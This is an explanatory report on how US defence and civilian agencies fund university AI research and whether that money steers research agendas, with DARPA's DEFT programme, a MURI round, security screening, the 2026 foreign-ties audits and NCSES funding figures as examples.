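# Government and Military Funding of University AI Research and Its Effect on Research Agendas

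## What would it mean for a sponsor to steer AI research?

Governments pay for a large part of university research on artificial intelligence (AI). In the United States, federal agencies provided roughly 70 per cent of funding for university computer science research from 1973 to the late 1990s, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, was arguably the first major investor in AI and remains a major one, as Widder, Gururaja and Suchman noted in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024). Whether this money changes what researchers study is disputed.

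A research agenda is the set of questions, methods and problems that a researcher, a laboratory or a whole field chooses to work on. A sponsor steers an agenda when the agenda changes in a way that it would not have without the sponsor. The change may be good or bad, and it may be unintended. Steering in this sense is hard to prove, because a military grant for a piece of work is not by itself evidence that the money changed the work.

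### How a laboratory lives on grants

A hypothetical but typical university speech and language laboratory has one professor, six doctoral students, two postdoctoral researchers, an engineer and a room of processors. The university pays most of the professor's salary and maintains the building. Grants cover nearly everything else, including stipends, wages, machines and data. The professor writes the proposals, the university submits them and an agency decides which to fund. Grants last only a few years, so the professor is usually writing the next proposal during the current project.

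According to the National Research Council, the federal government covered 59 to 76 per cent of yearly spending on research equipment in university computer science between 1981 and 1995, and much of its research funding supported graduate students. Gläser and Velarde, in *Changing Funding Arrangements and the Production of Scientific Knowledge* (2018), call funding "an indispensable condition for almost all research". Grants motivate scientists by letting them do more, with more students and temporary staff, rather than by making them rich, as a physics blogger explained in *Government Science Funding Isn't a Precision Tool* (4gravitons, 2025).

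### Who decides

A mission agency buys research that serves its ministry's task. The best known in AI is DARPA, the DoD's advanced research agency, which was founded in 1958 and has at times been called ARPA. Such an agency begins with a funding call, a public document that describes the research it wants to fund. DARPA usually issues a Broad Agency Announcement, and it has published the guide its staff follow (DARPA, 2023). A call for a single programme normally sets out technical goals, metrics and thresholds before anyone has submitted a proposal.

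One official, the programme manager, defines the programme, chooses the teams and decides whether their funding continues. Under the guide, the manager may hold a "Proposers Day" to explain the programme, and reads short abstracts to tell applicants whether a full proposal is worth submitting. The manager also picks the reviewers, who must be government staff, though outside specialists may advise. Three criteria are compulsory: scientific and technical merit, relevance to DARPA's mission, and realistic costs. The manager then recommends awards based on the reviews, the specialists' advice and "independent judgment", and the director of the technical office checks that the recommendations match DARPA's needs. However, managers may not try to replace a proposer's original ideas with their own.

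Research can be relevant to a sponsor's mission without producing a weapon. In an open call, DARPA's Defense Sciences Office invited "revolutionary advances" for national security and excluded work that would mainly bring evolutionary improvements. Such a condition favours ambitious research that is likely to fail, whatever its topic.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US civilian funder of academic computer science, relies on peer review. Programme officers consult outside experts and make a recommendation, and a division director, who is a career civil servant, generally decides, as Zhang explained in *Trump Gives Political Appointees Final Say on Grants* (2025). The two criteria for judging proposals, which the National Science Board (2026) has reaffirmed, are Intellectual Merit and Broader Impacts, meaning benefits to society, and applicants do not have to show that their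 work has a military use.

NSF is a useful but imperfect comparison for the DoD, because its peer reviewers and managers also influence which research it funds, and its review process is changing. Ian Banks of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called review committees "notoriously conservative" in Zhang's article and said they are less likely to favour novel or risky proposals. Stone (2026), in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, announced a more deliberate approach to building the agency's portfolio of grants. McKenzie (2026) reports in *FYI science policy briefs* that the agency has cut the minimum number of reviewers for most proposals from three to two, and that in some cases only one of them must come from outside. An executive order of August 2025 goes much further, directing agencies to give political appointees the final say over grants and to treat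 peer review as advice.

### Basic and applied research

DoD budgets sort research by purpose. Basic research, category 6.1, is study aimed at fundamental knowledge "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind", while applied research, category 6.2, is study of how to meet "a recognized and specific need" (National Academies, *U.S. Army Futures Command Research Program Realignment*, 2022). For DoD grants, basic research also includes graduate fellowships and research instruments (*2 C.F.R. § 1108.70*, 2020).

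Researchers who accept military money often care about the distinction between basic and applied research, but the line is blurry. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Department of Defense Basic Research* (2005), which drew on interviews with about 140 programme managers and researchers, found no significant misuse of money budgeted for basic research (category 6.1). It nevertheless concluded that the test of having no application in mind mainly serves budget accounting. The test is especially awkward in AI because so much of the research is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. For example, a program that transcribes a doctor's dictation can also transcribe an intercepted telephone call.

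The committee's list of working conditions is more helpful. In the committee's view, basic research needs freedom to change goals after a discovery, freedom to publish, stable funding and no limits on researchers' nationality. Restrictions on results, promises to deliver capabilities, and contracts that fix the problem, method and staff conflict with basic research. Two laboratories with 6.1 grants can differ greatly in how freely they can choose their next research question.

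### Ways to change an agenda

The simplest way for a sponsor to steer research is to choose among proposals. This changes the mix of funded work even if no researcher changes plans. Laboratories whose work fits the sponsor's priorities grow, while others shrink or look for funding elsewhere.

Adaptation means that researchers change their plans to win or keep funding. Widder and colleagues argue that DoD funding calls lead applicants to think about research problems as the department does, because this improves their chances. They rely on the text of the calls, which is better evidence of the incentive than of how applicants respond. Gläser and Velarde expect more generally that the more funding depends on specific research content, the harder researchers may find it to maintain their own programmes.

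A sponsor can also make a field grow by funding the training of students, which is slower and probably harder to reverse. A grant for speech recognition produces graduates who know speech recognition, and some of them become professors, who then train students and review proposals. Computing as a whole grew with federal money in roughly this way. The National Research Council's history of computing lists 6 American university departments of computer science and engineering in 1965 and 148 in 1995, while yearly doctorates in computer science rose from 19 in 1966 to over 900. Those totals show that the field expanded, but not which of its branches owed their size to a sponsor's preferences.

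A sponsor can also supply data and tests. In a shared evaluation, several teams run their systems on the same task and data, and the organisers score every system by the same measure. Once a sponsor pays for thousands of hours of transcribed speech and a scoring method, the problem becomes cheaper to study, even for people who never applied for a grant. Everyone also gets the same idea of what counts as progress from the shared measure.

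Restrictions steer research by limiting which projects and partners researchers can choose. If a contract requires permission to publish, a student who needs publications for a career has reason to avoid the project. Limits on foreign partners rule out some collaborations altogether, and civilian agencies impose them too. McKenzie reported in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (2026) that research organisations have warned that NSF's proposed rules could discourage useful international work.

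Lastly, a sponsor can steer research by withdrawing funding. This can shrink a subject, and the prospect of it can make researchers cautious well in advance. In May 2026, the White House budget office proposed a rule that would let agencies terminate active grants at any time based on agency priorities (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*). The rule is not final. NSF has dropped its own matching provisions for now, and Congress has blocked further action on the rule until 11 December (Knott, 2026, *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules*).

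### When the sponsor has changed nothing

From outside, all of this can look much like no steering at all. The main alternative to adaptation is relabelling, in which researchers describe their work in the sponsor's terms and carry on as before. Our professor adds a paragraph about noisy battlefield radio to a proposal on noisy speech, wins the grant and runs the experiments already planned. The 4gravitons post treats such "branding" as a normal part of how grants work, and its author doubts that most governments have detailed control over what scientists do. Agency staff can relabel work too. Jesus Soriano, an NSF programme officer and union president whom Zhang quoted, described staff spending hours "sanitizing" proposals that contained politically unwelcome words. Relabelling may also become adaptation, for example if the paragraph about battlefield radio turns into a promised test on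 battlefield radio.

The other rival explanation is that the sponsor follows the field. Widder and colleagues describe a "mutual enlistment" in which researchers take up military priorities, and those priorities in turn depend on the technologies laboratories can offer. DARPA's procedures make this plausible. The agency may circulate a draft call for comment among likely applicants, and some of its staff are on loan from universities. When a call for work on some method appears just as papers on that method multiply, researchers may well have persuaded the agency to issue it.

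### A worked example

Suppose a sponsor receives 100 equally good proposals, 40 of which have military relevance, and can fund 20. If it judges on merit alone, its choice is effectively random, and on average 20 × 40/100 = 8 of its grants go to relevant work. If it requires relevance, all 20 do. This is the largest effect that selection alone can have here, and it occurs even though every researcher still proposes exactly what they wanted to do.

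If a second, civilian funder has 20 grants of its own, the effect on the whole body of funded work depends heavily on how it awards them.

| Arrangement | Relevant grants | Other grants | Relevant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sponsor, merit alone | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| One sponsor, relevance required | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Two funders, merit alone | 16 | 24 | 40% |
| Sponsor requires relevance, civilian funder takes only the others | 20 | 20 | 50% |
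| Sponsor requires relevance, civilian funder ignores relevance | 25 | 15 | 62.5% |

A civilian funder that takes only the other proposals thus offsets most of the shift. The relevant share is then 50 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if merit alone decided. The civilian funder would have to make 30 grants instead of 20 to offset the whole shift. Anyone who studied only the defence sponsor's awards would greatly overstate the effect on the field.

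The result also depends on whether the defence money would have been spent on research without the sponsor. If not, the civilian funder would have made its 20 awards by merit, and 12 would have gone to other work. With the sponsor present and the civilian funder supporting only other work, that work gets 20 awards, a gain of eight. But if the government would have spent the same sum without the relevance requirement, other work would have received 24 awards, so the requirement reduces its total by four. People who disagree about military funding are sometimes making these two different comparisons.

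The example holds the proposals fixed, but real researchers can change theirs. If 55 of the 100 mentioned a military use the following year, it would be impossible to tell from the count alone whether fifteen people had changed their research plans or only their introductions.

### Why the counterfactual is hard to observe

Showing that a sponsor steered research requires knowing what the researchers would have studied without its funding, which nobody can observe. Comparing laboratories with and without defence grants is a poor substitute, because researchers apply to sponsors whose interests they expect to fit. Money is also interchangeable within a laboratory. A professor with two grants can charge already planned work to one and use the other to try something new, so the project charged to a sponsor's grant may not be the one the sponsor made possible.

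A sponsor's effect on research agendas is hard to measure for the same reasons that the benefits of federal research are hard to quantify. The National Research Council's history of computing gave four: much of the output is intangible, products may follow decades later, some results have no visible effect until another technology catches up, and projects that look like failures often hold lessons for later research. Gläser and Laudel, in *Governing Science* (2016), reviewed the research on how science policy affects the content of science and concluded that little was known. They also distinguished studies that look for the effects of a particular policy from studies that investigate what shaped a piece of research and count policy as one factor among several. The second approach seems safer here, because a study that begins with the sponsor can easily miss other influences.

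Several kinds of evidence can help show whether a sponsor steered research, but each has limits. Funding calls show what a sponsor wanted but not how researchers responded. Proposals and contracts are more informative when they can be compared with the papers that followed. If the wording of the proposals changed but the papers did not, researchers probably relabelled their work rather than redirected it. Researchers can explain their choices in interviews, but people forget, and few like to admit that they chose a topic for the money. When a sponsor's rules or budget change suddenly, research before and after can be compared, preferably alongside a field or country where nothing changed. Economists can also compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly lost. This comes closest to an experiment, but it measures only the effect of holding the grant. If the losers had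 already tailored their proposals to the call, or go on to use the sponsor's data and tests, the two groups will look alike and the study will understate the steering.

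## How does defence money reach a university AI lab, and on what conditions?

The professor who runs our hypothetical speech laboratory could seek DoD money in several ways. They differ mainly in how much of the research question the sponsor has settled before the professor starts writing the proposal.

### Who sets the question

Single-investigator grants give researchers the most freedom to choose their own questions. The Army Research Office, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research each invite proposals for basic research and list the fields that their programme officers cover. A professor typically sends an officer a short description of an idea and decides whether to write a full proposal after learning whether the officer is interested, so the officer's interests still influence who applies.

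The same three offices run the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), which pays for larger teams. Agency staff write MURI's topics, and professors compete with research proposals on them. DARPA decides more in advance, including the timetable, and leaves teams mainly to propose methods. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, works in much the same way.

A university-affiliated research centre (UARC) is a laboratory that a university runs under a long-term arrangement with the DoD, such as the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The DoD can assign work to a UARC without a competition if the work falls within the centre's recognised areas of expertise, so the DoD usually chooses the research question.

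Some sponsors also send their own staff to campus. In the Air Force–MIT AI Accelerator, which opened in 2019, Air Force personnel work in project teams with MIT researchers. This lets the sponsor influence a research question while the work is under way. Because the researchers can also influence what the sponsor wants, it is especially hard to tell which side influenced the other.

Capacity grants fund a university's ability to do research as well as particular projects. The US Army Materiel Command is providing $9.9 million over five years for a centre called COMMAND-AI at Prairie View A&M University, a historically Black university in Texas, according to the university's *PVAMU awarded nearly $10 million to advance artificial intelligence for national defense* (2026). The grant is one of the largest federal research grants in the university's history. The centre's researchers will apply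 AI to manufacturing, communications and cybersecurity, and the grant will also support new doctoral programmes in computer science and mechanical engineering. Clark Atlanta University received a similar sum through a federal programme for historically Black and other minority-serving institutions, according to 95.5 WSB's *Clark Atlanta University receives nearly $10 million to expand artificial intelligence research* (2026). It will spend the money on AI research, new courses and faculty, and on strengthening chemistry, mathematics and physics.

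In these cases the sponsor chooses a broad field and the university decides much of the detail. The funding could still have a large effect on research agendas, because it helps determine which subjects a university can teach to doctoral level. Prairie View's future computer science students will have a defence-funded AI centre at their university, which may divert some of them from other research. But without the grant, some might have had no doctoral programme there at all.

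The DoD also runs smaller schemes. The Dallas Express reported that it was distributing $19.2 million among 29 teams in 14 states that get little defence research money, or about $660,000 per team. Another scheme pays for equipment but not for the research itself, and has $28 million for fiscal year 2027, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *2027 Department of War (DoW) Defense University Research Instrumentation Program (DURIP)*. Funding equipment is a fairly weak way to steer research, because a lab can later use the equipment on projects the sponsor never saw.

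Political oversight of grants extends to these schemes. In a 2026 funding call for equipment at historically Black and tribal colleges, the Department of War cited the August 2025 executive order on political appointees' control of grants.

### A MURI round from topic to award

On 29 October 2026 the DoD announced $150 million in MURI awards to 20 teams at 57 institutions. The competition had begun a year and a half earlier, when the Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program* (2025) listed 22 topics. The Air Force office wrote five of the topics, the Army office eight and the Navy office nine.

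At least four of the 22 topics concerned AI. The Navy wanted research on evaluating and monitoring large generative models, and on brain-inspired neural models for robots. The Army wanted work on ontologies, or structured descriptions of concepts, for machine learning, and the Air Force wanted work on "Ethical Constructs and Adaptive Learning Systems". Some of the other topics were far from AI, such as communication in fungal networks. An AI researcher whose interests matched none of the topics had to wait for another list or try a different funding channel.

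None of the AI topics is exclusively military. Civilian laboratories also want to know how to evaluate generative models, and the staff who wrote that topic may simply have noticed a problem that researchers were already discussing. The offices told applicants that the topic descriptions were not meant to restrict approaches.

Each topic had at least one Topic Chief, an agency official who answered questions and led the evaluation. Teams could first submit a white paper of up to four pages, due on 2 May 2025, which had to cover the research and its potential impact on DoD capabilities. The Topic Chief, alone or with a panel, then encouraged or discouraged a full proposal. A Topic Chief could also suggest changes to the team. This advice was informal, so a discouraged team could still apply, but it had to write a 25-page technical proposal knowing that the official leading the evaluation had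 advised against it.

Full proposals were due in September. Reviewers considered scientific merit, the potential to advance fundamental understanding of the topic, and relevance to the DoD's mission. They also considered the team, its facilities, its links to defence laboratories and industry, and its costs. Outside specialists could advise, but only government personnel could choose the winners.

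Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026), which relays the department's announcement, gives the numbers at each stage:

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| White papers | 451 | – |
| Full proposals | 74 | 16% |
| Awards | 20 | 27% |

Most of the selection thus happened when teams had written only a few pages. Comparing the 20 winners with the 54 unsuccessful full proposals would miss this larger cut, in which the Topic Chiefs had already considered "potential DoD interest". It would also miss everyone who read the list of topics and did not apply.

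If each award covers one topic, at least two of the 22 topics received no funding. The offices had warned that they might fund no proposal on a given topic. They had also expected to have about $170 million, which is $20 million more than they awarded. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2020 University Research Funding Awards* reports a larger earlier round, in which 26 teams received $185 million.

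The average MURI award is $7.5 million over five years, or $1.5 million a year for a team that usually spans several universities. Reviewers may fund only part of a proposal, in which case the lead researcher and the government agree on changes. The sponsor can continue to influence the research throughout the award. The Office of Naval Research attributes MURI's success to close management by programme officers and "their active role in providing research guidance". Such guidance might be a useful suggestion from a well-informed colleague, or it might be something researchers effectively have to follow.

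### What DARPA wanted from DEFT

DARPA's 2012 call for research under its Deep Exploration and Filtering of Text (DEFT) programme shows how much more a sponsor can specify. DARPA wanted software that could find information that a text implies but never states. For example, an intelligence analyst who reads in one message that a man has sold his car, and in another that a neighbour will be feeding his dog, might suspect that the man is going away, even though neither message refers to a journey.

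DARPA's *Deep Exploration and Filtering of Text (DEFT)* (2012) describes a complete system for analysts and "the warfighter". The system would sort through reports and conversations, group documents about a possible new development, and send an alert with a short list of points that might belong in a report. DARPA planned to spend four and a half years on it, in three 18-month phases.

DARPA divided the work among research teams, data creators and a single integrator. The research teams would write algorithms, such as ones that recognise when two passages describe the same event or when one event caused another. The data creators would collect and annotate text and speech. The integrator would combine the best algorithms into a system and take it to military and intelligence users, so it needed a Top Secret facility clearance. Research teams needed no clearance, so a university laboratory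 could take part without seeing classified data.

Within this plan, research teams could propose up to five algorithms and suggest how to test each one. DARPA also strongly encouraged them to make their software open source, which would let people outside the programme use it.

The agency kept tighter control of the data. Data creators had to offer at least one foreign language from a list of ten that included Pashto, Dari, Urdu, dialectal Arabic, and Tagalog, Cebuano and Ilocano from the Philippines. The list omitted Hindi and French, so the agency evidently didn't choose languages mainly by number of speakers. Recorded conversations had to include ambiguous language and discussion of plans and decisions. Such requirements can affect research long after a programme ends.

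#### Scoring proposals and results

DARPA used its three standard criteria and ranked scientific and technical merit first. The integrator also had to show that it could get the technology into use. Reviewers were to judge merit in fairly practical terms, by checking whether the approach was feasible and complete, the tasks were logically ordered, and the deliverables were clear. A proposal to spend four years exploring a puzzling question, without knowing what might result, would probably have scored badly on merit before anyone considered its military relevance.

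The main measure of results was the F-score, which combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of a system's answers that are right. Recall (R) is the share of the right answers that it finds. The F-score is their harmonic mean:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose some documents contain 100 causal links, and a program reports 80 links, of which 60 are right. Its precision is 60/80 = 75 per cent, its recall is 60/100 = 60 per cent, and its F-score is about 67 per cent. DARPA wanted each algorithm to reach an F-score of at least 90 per cent by the end of the programme. A program that reported 90 links would need to get 86 of them right.

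Calculating an F-score requires an agreed set of right answers. It suits a task such as deciding whether two names refer to the same person, but is much less suitable for research on why a text is persuasive or how readers from different backgrounds interpret it. Teams could propose their own tests, but a question without clear right and wrong answers would have been awkward to fit into the programme.

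#### Deadlines and the end of funding

The timetable for the first phase was tight:

| Month | Planned event |
|---|---|
| 5 | Research teams deliver their first algorithms to the integrator |
| 7 | The integrator delivers algorithms to users, and research teams submit theirs for testing |
| 8 | Data creators deliver their first text and speech |
| 9 | The National Institute of Standards and Technology tests the algorithms |
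| 14 | Users evaluate the algorithms on classified data |
| 18 | The first phase ends |

DEFT's first algorithms were due three months before the programme's own data, so research teams would have had to start with software and data they already had. Applicants also had little time to invent a new line of research, because the first proposal deadline came eight weeks after DARPA's information day. This schedule suggests that DEFT initially worked more by selecting laboratories with suitable projects than by persuading laboratories to change direction. DARPA's *DEFT* page likewise describes the programme as building on existing academic research and earlier DARPA work.

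A laboratory could win a place by relabelling an existing project, but it would then have struggled to carry on exactly as before. Research teams had to deliver algorithms nine times in 54 months, adapt them to the integrator's specifications and help fix them when performance fell. DARPA also expected to collect feedback from users, after which "the research will be adjusted accordingly".

DEFT could continue past its first phase only if users confirmed that it had clearly helped their operations. A university team might do well in every test and still lose the remaining three years of funding because the combined system was of little use to analysts. A laboratory therefore has good reason to care about the sponsor's application even if its own contract covers only fundamental research.

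### Publication and export controls

Conditions on publication mostly limit which topics a university can take on, and conditions on foreign ties mostly limit whom its researchers can work with. Export controls can limit both topics and collaborators.

The basic policy on publication is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which the Reagan administration issued in 1985. Under the directive, the government leaves fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and uses classification when it needs secrecy. Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely.

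A 2010 DoD memorandum applies the fundamental research policy to grants and contracts, and the Office of Naval Research's MURI call sets out the terms. Basic research counts as fundamental wherever a university or company carries it out. Applied research counts only if a university performs it on campus, and more advanced development does not count. A professor could therefore publish an applied study from a campus laboratory without restriction, while colleagues doing the same study at the university's off-campus centre might need permission.

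The policy allows exceptions where statutes, regulations or executive orders impose limits. The DoD can also restrict applied research on campus in "rare and exceptional circumstances", when the results would probably reveal the performance of a military system or a unique and critical manufacturing technology, and the contract records the restriction. These DoD restrictions are more likely to affect AI researchers who test a method on a military system, such as a particular radar, than those who develop the method on public data.

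Research that does not count as fundamental may require pre-publication review, in which DoD officials examine a paper before it appears. In the DEFT programme, DARPA expected that work on algorithms and data might be fundamental research, but that the integrator's work might be restricted. If a winning proposal did not count as fundamental, DARPA would either work with the proposer to change the project or require the proposer to accept restrictions. The first option clearly allows researchers to adapt their projects to DARPA's conditions, though it encourages more open research.

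Restrictions on publication also affect who can do the research. US export controls can require a licence before a researcher shares controlled technology with a foreign national, even one in the same laboratory. Fundamental research is generally exempt because its results are meant for publication. If a university lets a sponsor block publication, it can lose that exemption, and the professor may then have to keep some foreign doctoral students off the project or wait for a licence. Some universities refuse such terms, so their researchers cannot take on the project.

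### Screening researchers' foreign ties

Even when researchers can publish freely, the DoD checks their connections abroad. Under a June 2023 policy, it reviews the lead researchers and anyone else who contributes substantially to a project after selecting the proposal on technical merit. Officials look for links to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in the researchers' biographies and declarations of other funding. They use a table called a decision matrix to determine how the department should respond to any risks they find.

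Some foreign ties rule out an award. The DoD cannot fund a university that hosts a Confucius Institute (a cultural institute supported by the Chinese government) or a project whose key researchers take part in what US law calls a malign foreign talent recruitment programme. In other cases, the university can often agree to measures that reduce the risk, and it can challenge a rejection. Anyone who joins the team later must also pass the review.

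The department updated the matrix in March 2026, as Hogan Lovells describes in *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*. The new version refers officials to several lists of prohibited entities. One covers Chinese military companies operating in the United States. Another, the Section 1286 list, is named after a provision of the 2019 defence authorisation act and covers foreign institutions that the department associates with threats to US-funded research.

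These rules may affect what researchers study, even though in principle they do not restrict topics. A professor can study machine translation with a colleague in Toronto instead of one in Hefei, but a project may depend on a particular colleague's data, equipment or expertise. Researchers may also avoid harmless contacts if they cannot predict how officials will interpret them.

That prediction may become harder as the DoD automates its checks. Sternstein (2026) reported in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* that the department's inspector general had found two overseers responsible for vetting 27,000 research awards and judged this insufficient. The department now plans to use AI to screen academics, including those who study AI. Writing a paper with a scientist in China is not enough on its own to justify refusing money, so the software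 has to consider more than a list of co-authors and distinguish old ties from current ones.

David Cattler, who formerly led the agency that vets people for security clearances, told Sternstein that such tools are very useful for finding patterns in large datasets but that human analysts should assess context and intent. Some academics fear a repeat of the China Initiative, under which the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and later dropped nearly all the charges. The department has a strong case for automating the first search because it has so few staff for so many awards, but the same shortage may leave nobody with time to question the results.

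### The 2026 audits

In August 2026 the DoD moved from screening individual researchers to examining whole universities. It ordered 30 institutions to review their academic, financial and research ties with foreign entities of concern, and to report by 31 August. According to a Department of War press release, eligibility for future federal research funding depends on the review and on plans to reduce any risks, including by ending problematic partnerships.

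The Pentagon ordered an audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions and gave the universities about two weeks to comply. It did not name them, but an unnamed official said they included Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*). The latest Section 1286 list had 130 institutions, most of them Chinese, including the University of Science and Technology of China. Physics World noted that universities stood to lose money from DARPA, the Navy and the Air Force, and that such losses could close entire research groups.

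Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. She told Hollingsworth that the council had helped the government develop the original list, and that most of its members had since moved away from research partnerships with the listed institutions. She also worried that the department would hold universities responsible for partnerships that predated the list. In Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships 'damaging for both'* (2026), other critics said the "steady erosion" of research ties was harming both countries.

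All 30 audited universities complied. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reported that the audits led to more than 80 "termination-related actions". The College Fix's *Universities end 80 foreign agreements after national security audit* (2026) counted 80 relationships that universities had ended or would end. These totals are a poor measure of lost research because an agreement may support a busy joint laboratory or exist only on paper, and if Spreitzer is right, much of the collaboration had stopped before the audits began.

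Universities ended some of these agreements as a precaution, even though the list did not name the partner institutions. The DoD praised seven universities, including Penn State and the University of Texas at Austin, for going beyond minimum compliance. This gives other universities a reason to avoid more partners than the rules require, especially when a foreign agreement is worth far less to them than their federal grants.

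The audits can also affect researchers who have never taken defence money if a university ends its agreement with a foreign partner to protect its grants. If our professor lost a DoD grant because of such a partner, a civilian agency might still pay for the collaboration, but that may not be enough to continue the project once the university has ended the agreement.

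## How much university computing research does defence pay for?

A university has more to lose from a dispute with the DoD when the department funds more of its research. The best figures come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a unit of NSF, which asks American universities every year how much they spent on research, in which fields, and who funded it. The national figures below are for fiscal 2024, which at most universities ran from July 2023 to June 2024.

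Universities spent $3,956 million on computer and information sciences research in fiscal year 2024, according to NCSES's *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026). The federal government supplied $2,597 million, or 66 per cent, close to the roughly 70 per cent that the National Research Council reported for 1973 to the late 1990s. The DoD supplied more of the federal money than any other agency, according to NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*.

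| Source of money for university computing research | $ million | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| DoD | 1,151 | 29% |
| NSF | 910 | 23% |
| Other federal agencies | 536 | 14% |
| Universities' own funds | 857 | 22% |
| Business | 188 | 5% |
| State and local government, nonprofits and others | 314 | 8% |

The DoD provided 44 per cent of federal funding for university computing research, and NSF provided 35 per cent. Across all fields, the DoD's share was only 16 per cent, because the health department provided 55 per cent and spent little of it on computing.

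Universities can freely choose how to spend only part of their own $857 million. Across all fields, about 30 per cent of what universities spend from their own funds goes on overheads that sponsors do not reimburse and on contributions to sponsored projects, according to NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds*. If computing is typical, that left about $600 million for computing research of their own choosing, roughly half of what the DoD spent.

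### Defence laboratories inside the totals

Five universities spent more than half of the DoD's $1,151 million: Johns Hopkins ($228 million), Georgia Tech ($168 million), the University of Southern California ($94 million), Penn State ($63 million) and Carnegie Mellon ($60 million).

Johns Hopkins leads because its figures include its university-affiliated research centre, the Applied Physics Laboratory. The laboratory spent $2,550 million on research in all fields in fiscal 2024, 62 per cent of the university's total. Its staff are mostly professional engineers and scientists, whose working lives have little in common with those of our professor and six doctoral students.

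Without the Johns Hopkins money, the DoD's share of federal computing funds falls to 39 per cent and NSF's rises to 38 per cent. This slightly overcorrects, because some of the $228 million must have gone to ordinary academics on the main campus. But other universities also run defence laboratories, including Georgia Tech, Penn State and the University of Texas at Austin. Excluding the DoD's computing money at those three as well reduces its share to 31 per cent, compared with NSF's 43 per cent. That certainly overcorrects, since all three have large computer science departments that compete for ordinary defence grants.

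A typical campus laboratory, then, probably receives similar amounts from the DoD and NSF. The DoD's effect on the field therefore depends heavily on how NSF chooses what to fund, as in the earlier worked example with two equal funders.

The more open competitions make up a small part of the total. A MURI round of 20 teams costs about $30 million a year, so five overlapping rounds of that size would cost about $150 million a year. The DoD paid for $10.2 billion of university research in fiscal 2024, so on this estimate MURI, one of its best-known programmes for academics, accounts for between 1 and 2 per cent of the money.

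### AI that the survey files elsewhere

The survey's totals are reliable, since 881 of 925 universities responded for fiscal 2024 and the agency had to estimate only 0.4 per cent of total spending (NCSES, 2025). It is less clear what counts as computing, and especially what counts as AI, which the figures do not separate from other computing subjects such as networks, databases and cybersecurity. If the DoD favours AI over those subjects more than NSF does, its share of AI research is higher than its share of computing research, but nobody can tell from these figures whether it does.

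A good deal of AI research is not recorded under computing. NCSES acknowledges that its fields do not always match the way universities organise their departments, so each university has to make its own adjustments. NCSES records $47 million of DoD-funded research at the University of California, Berkeley, of which $19,000 was in computing and $32 million in engineering. The University of Michigan reported $89 million from the DoD, with $43,000 in computing and $64 million in engineering. Both universities are leading centres of AI research, and at both the computer scientists work in an engineering college, so their defence-funded AI research was almost certainly counted as engineering.

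Federal agencies classify their own spending just as inconsistently. In NCSES's *Preliminary federal obligations for research, by agency and field of R&D*, which covers fiscal 2025 and all recipients, the Air Force put $12 million of its $3.4 billion under computing and $2.4 billion under engineering. The Army, with less than half as much research money, put $228 million under computing. The Air Force probably funds more computing research than its figure shows and records it as engineering.

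Some of the missing research is probably counted under electrical engineering, since many speech, vision and robotics laboratories belong to electrical engineering departments. The DoD provided 60 per cent of federal money for that field, or $1,939 million. It also provided a majority of the combined federal funding for computing and electrical engineering, but that total includes research on antennas, lasers and chips that is unrelated to AI.

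| What is counted | DoD, $ million | DoD share of federal money | NSF share of federal money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, all universities | 1,151 | 44% | 35% |
| Computing, without DoD money at Johns Hopkins | 923 | 39% | 38% |
| Computing, without DoD money at Johns Hopkins, Georgia Tech, Penn State and UT Austin | 648 | 31% | 43% |
| Computing and electrical engineering, all universities | 3,090 | 53% | 25% |

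The DoD probably pays for between a third and a half of federally funded university research in AI and related fields. Anyone who quotes a single percentage should say which laboratories and fields it covers.

These rows omit some defence research connected with universities. MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory for the DoD, and Carnegie Mellon runs the Software Engineering Institute. Both are federally funded research and development centres, a legal category of 41 centres that NCSES surveys separately. Lincoln Laboratory does broadly similar work to Johns Hopkins's Applied Physics Laboratory, but only the Johns Hopkins laboratory's work counts as university research. This is one reason MIT, with $33 million of DoD computing money, seems to do so much less for the department than Johns Hopkins.

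### How much one university can depend on the DoD

Defence's share of research spending differs greatly between universities. Georgia Tech spent $1,529 million on research in fiscal 2024, and $922 million of it, or 60 per cent, came from the DoD. The share was 44 per cent at Johns Hopkins and 30 per cent at Penn State, but only 6 per cent at Stanford and 4 per cent at Michigan. A threat to withdraw defence money would be a crisis for the whole university at Georgia Tech, while at Stanford it would mainly be a problem for particular laboratories.

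The DoD's share of research funding is harder to determine at Carnegie Mellon, which has one of the oldest and largest AI faculties in the world. It was 42 per cent according to a 2023 figure, but that may include the Software Engineering Institute, which the fiscal 2024 survey leaves out, so it can't safely be compared with the survey's figures. In the survey, the university spent $107 million of DoD money, 56 per cent of it on computing, compared with 11 per cent for universities as a whole. Defence money at Carnegie Mellon is therefore concentrated in the departments where AI researchers work.

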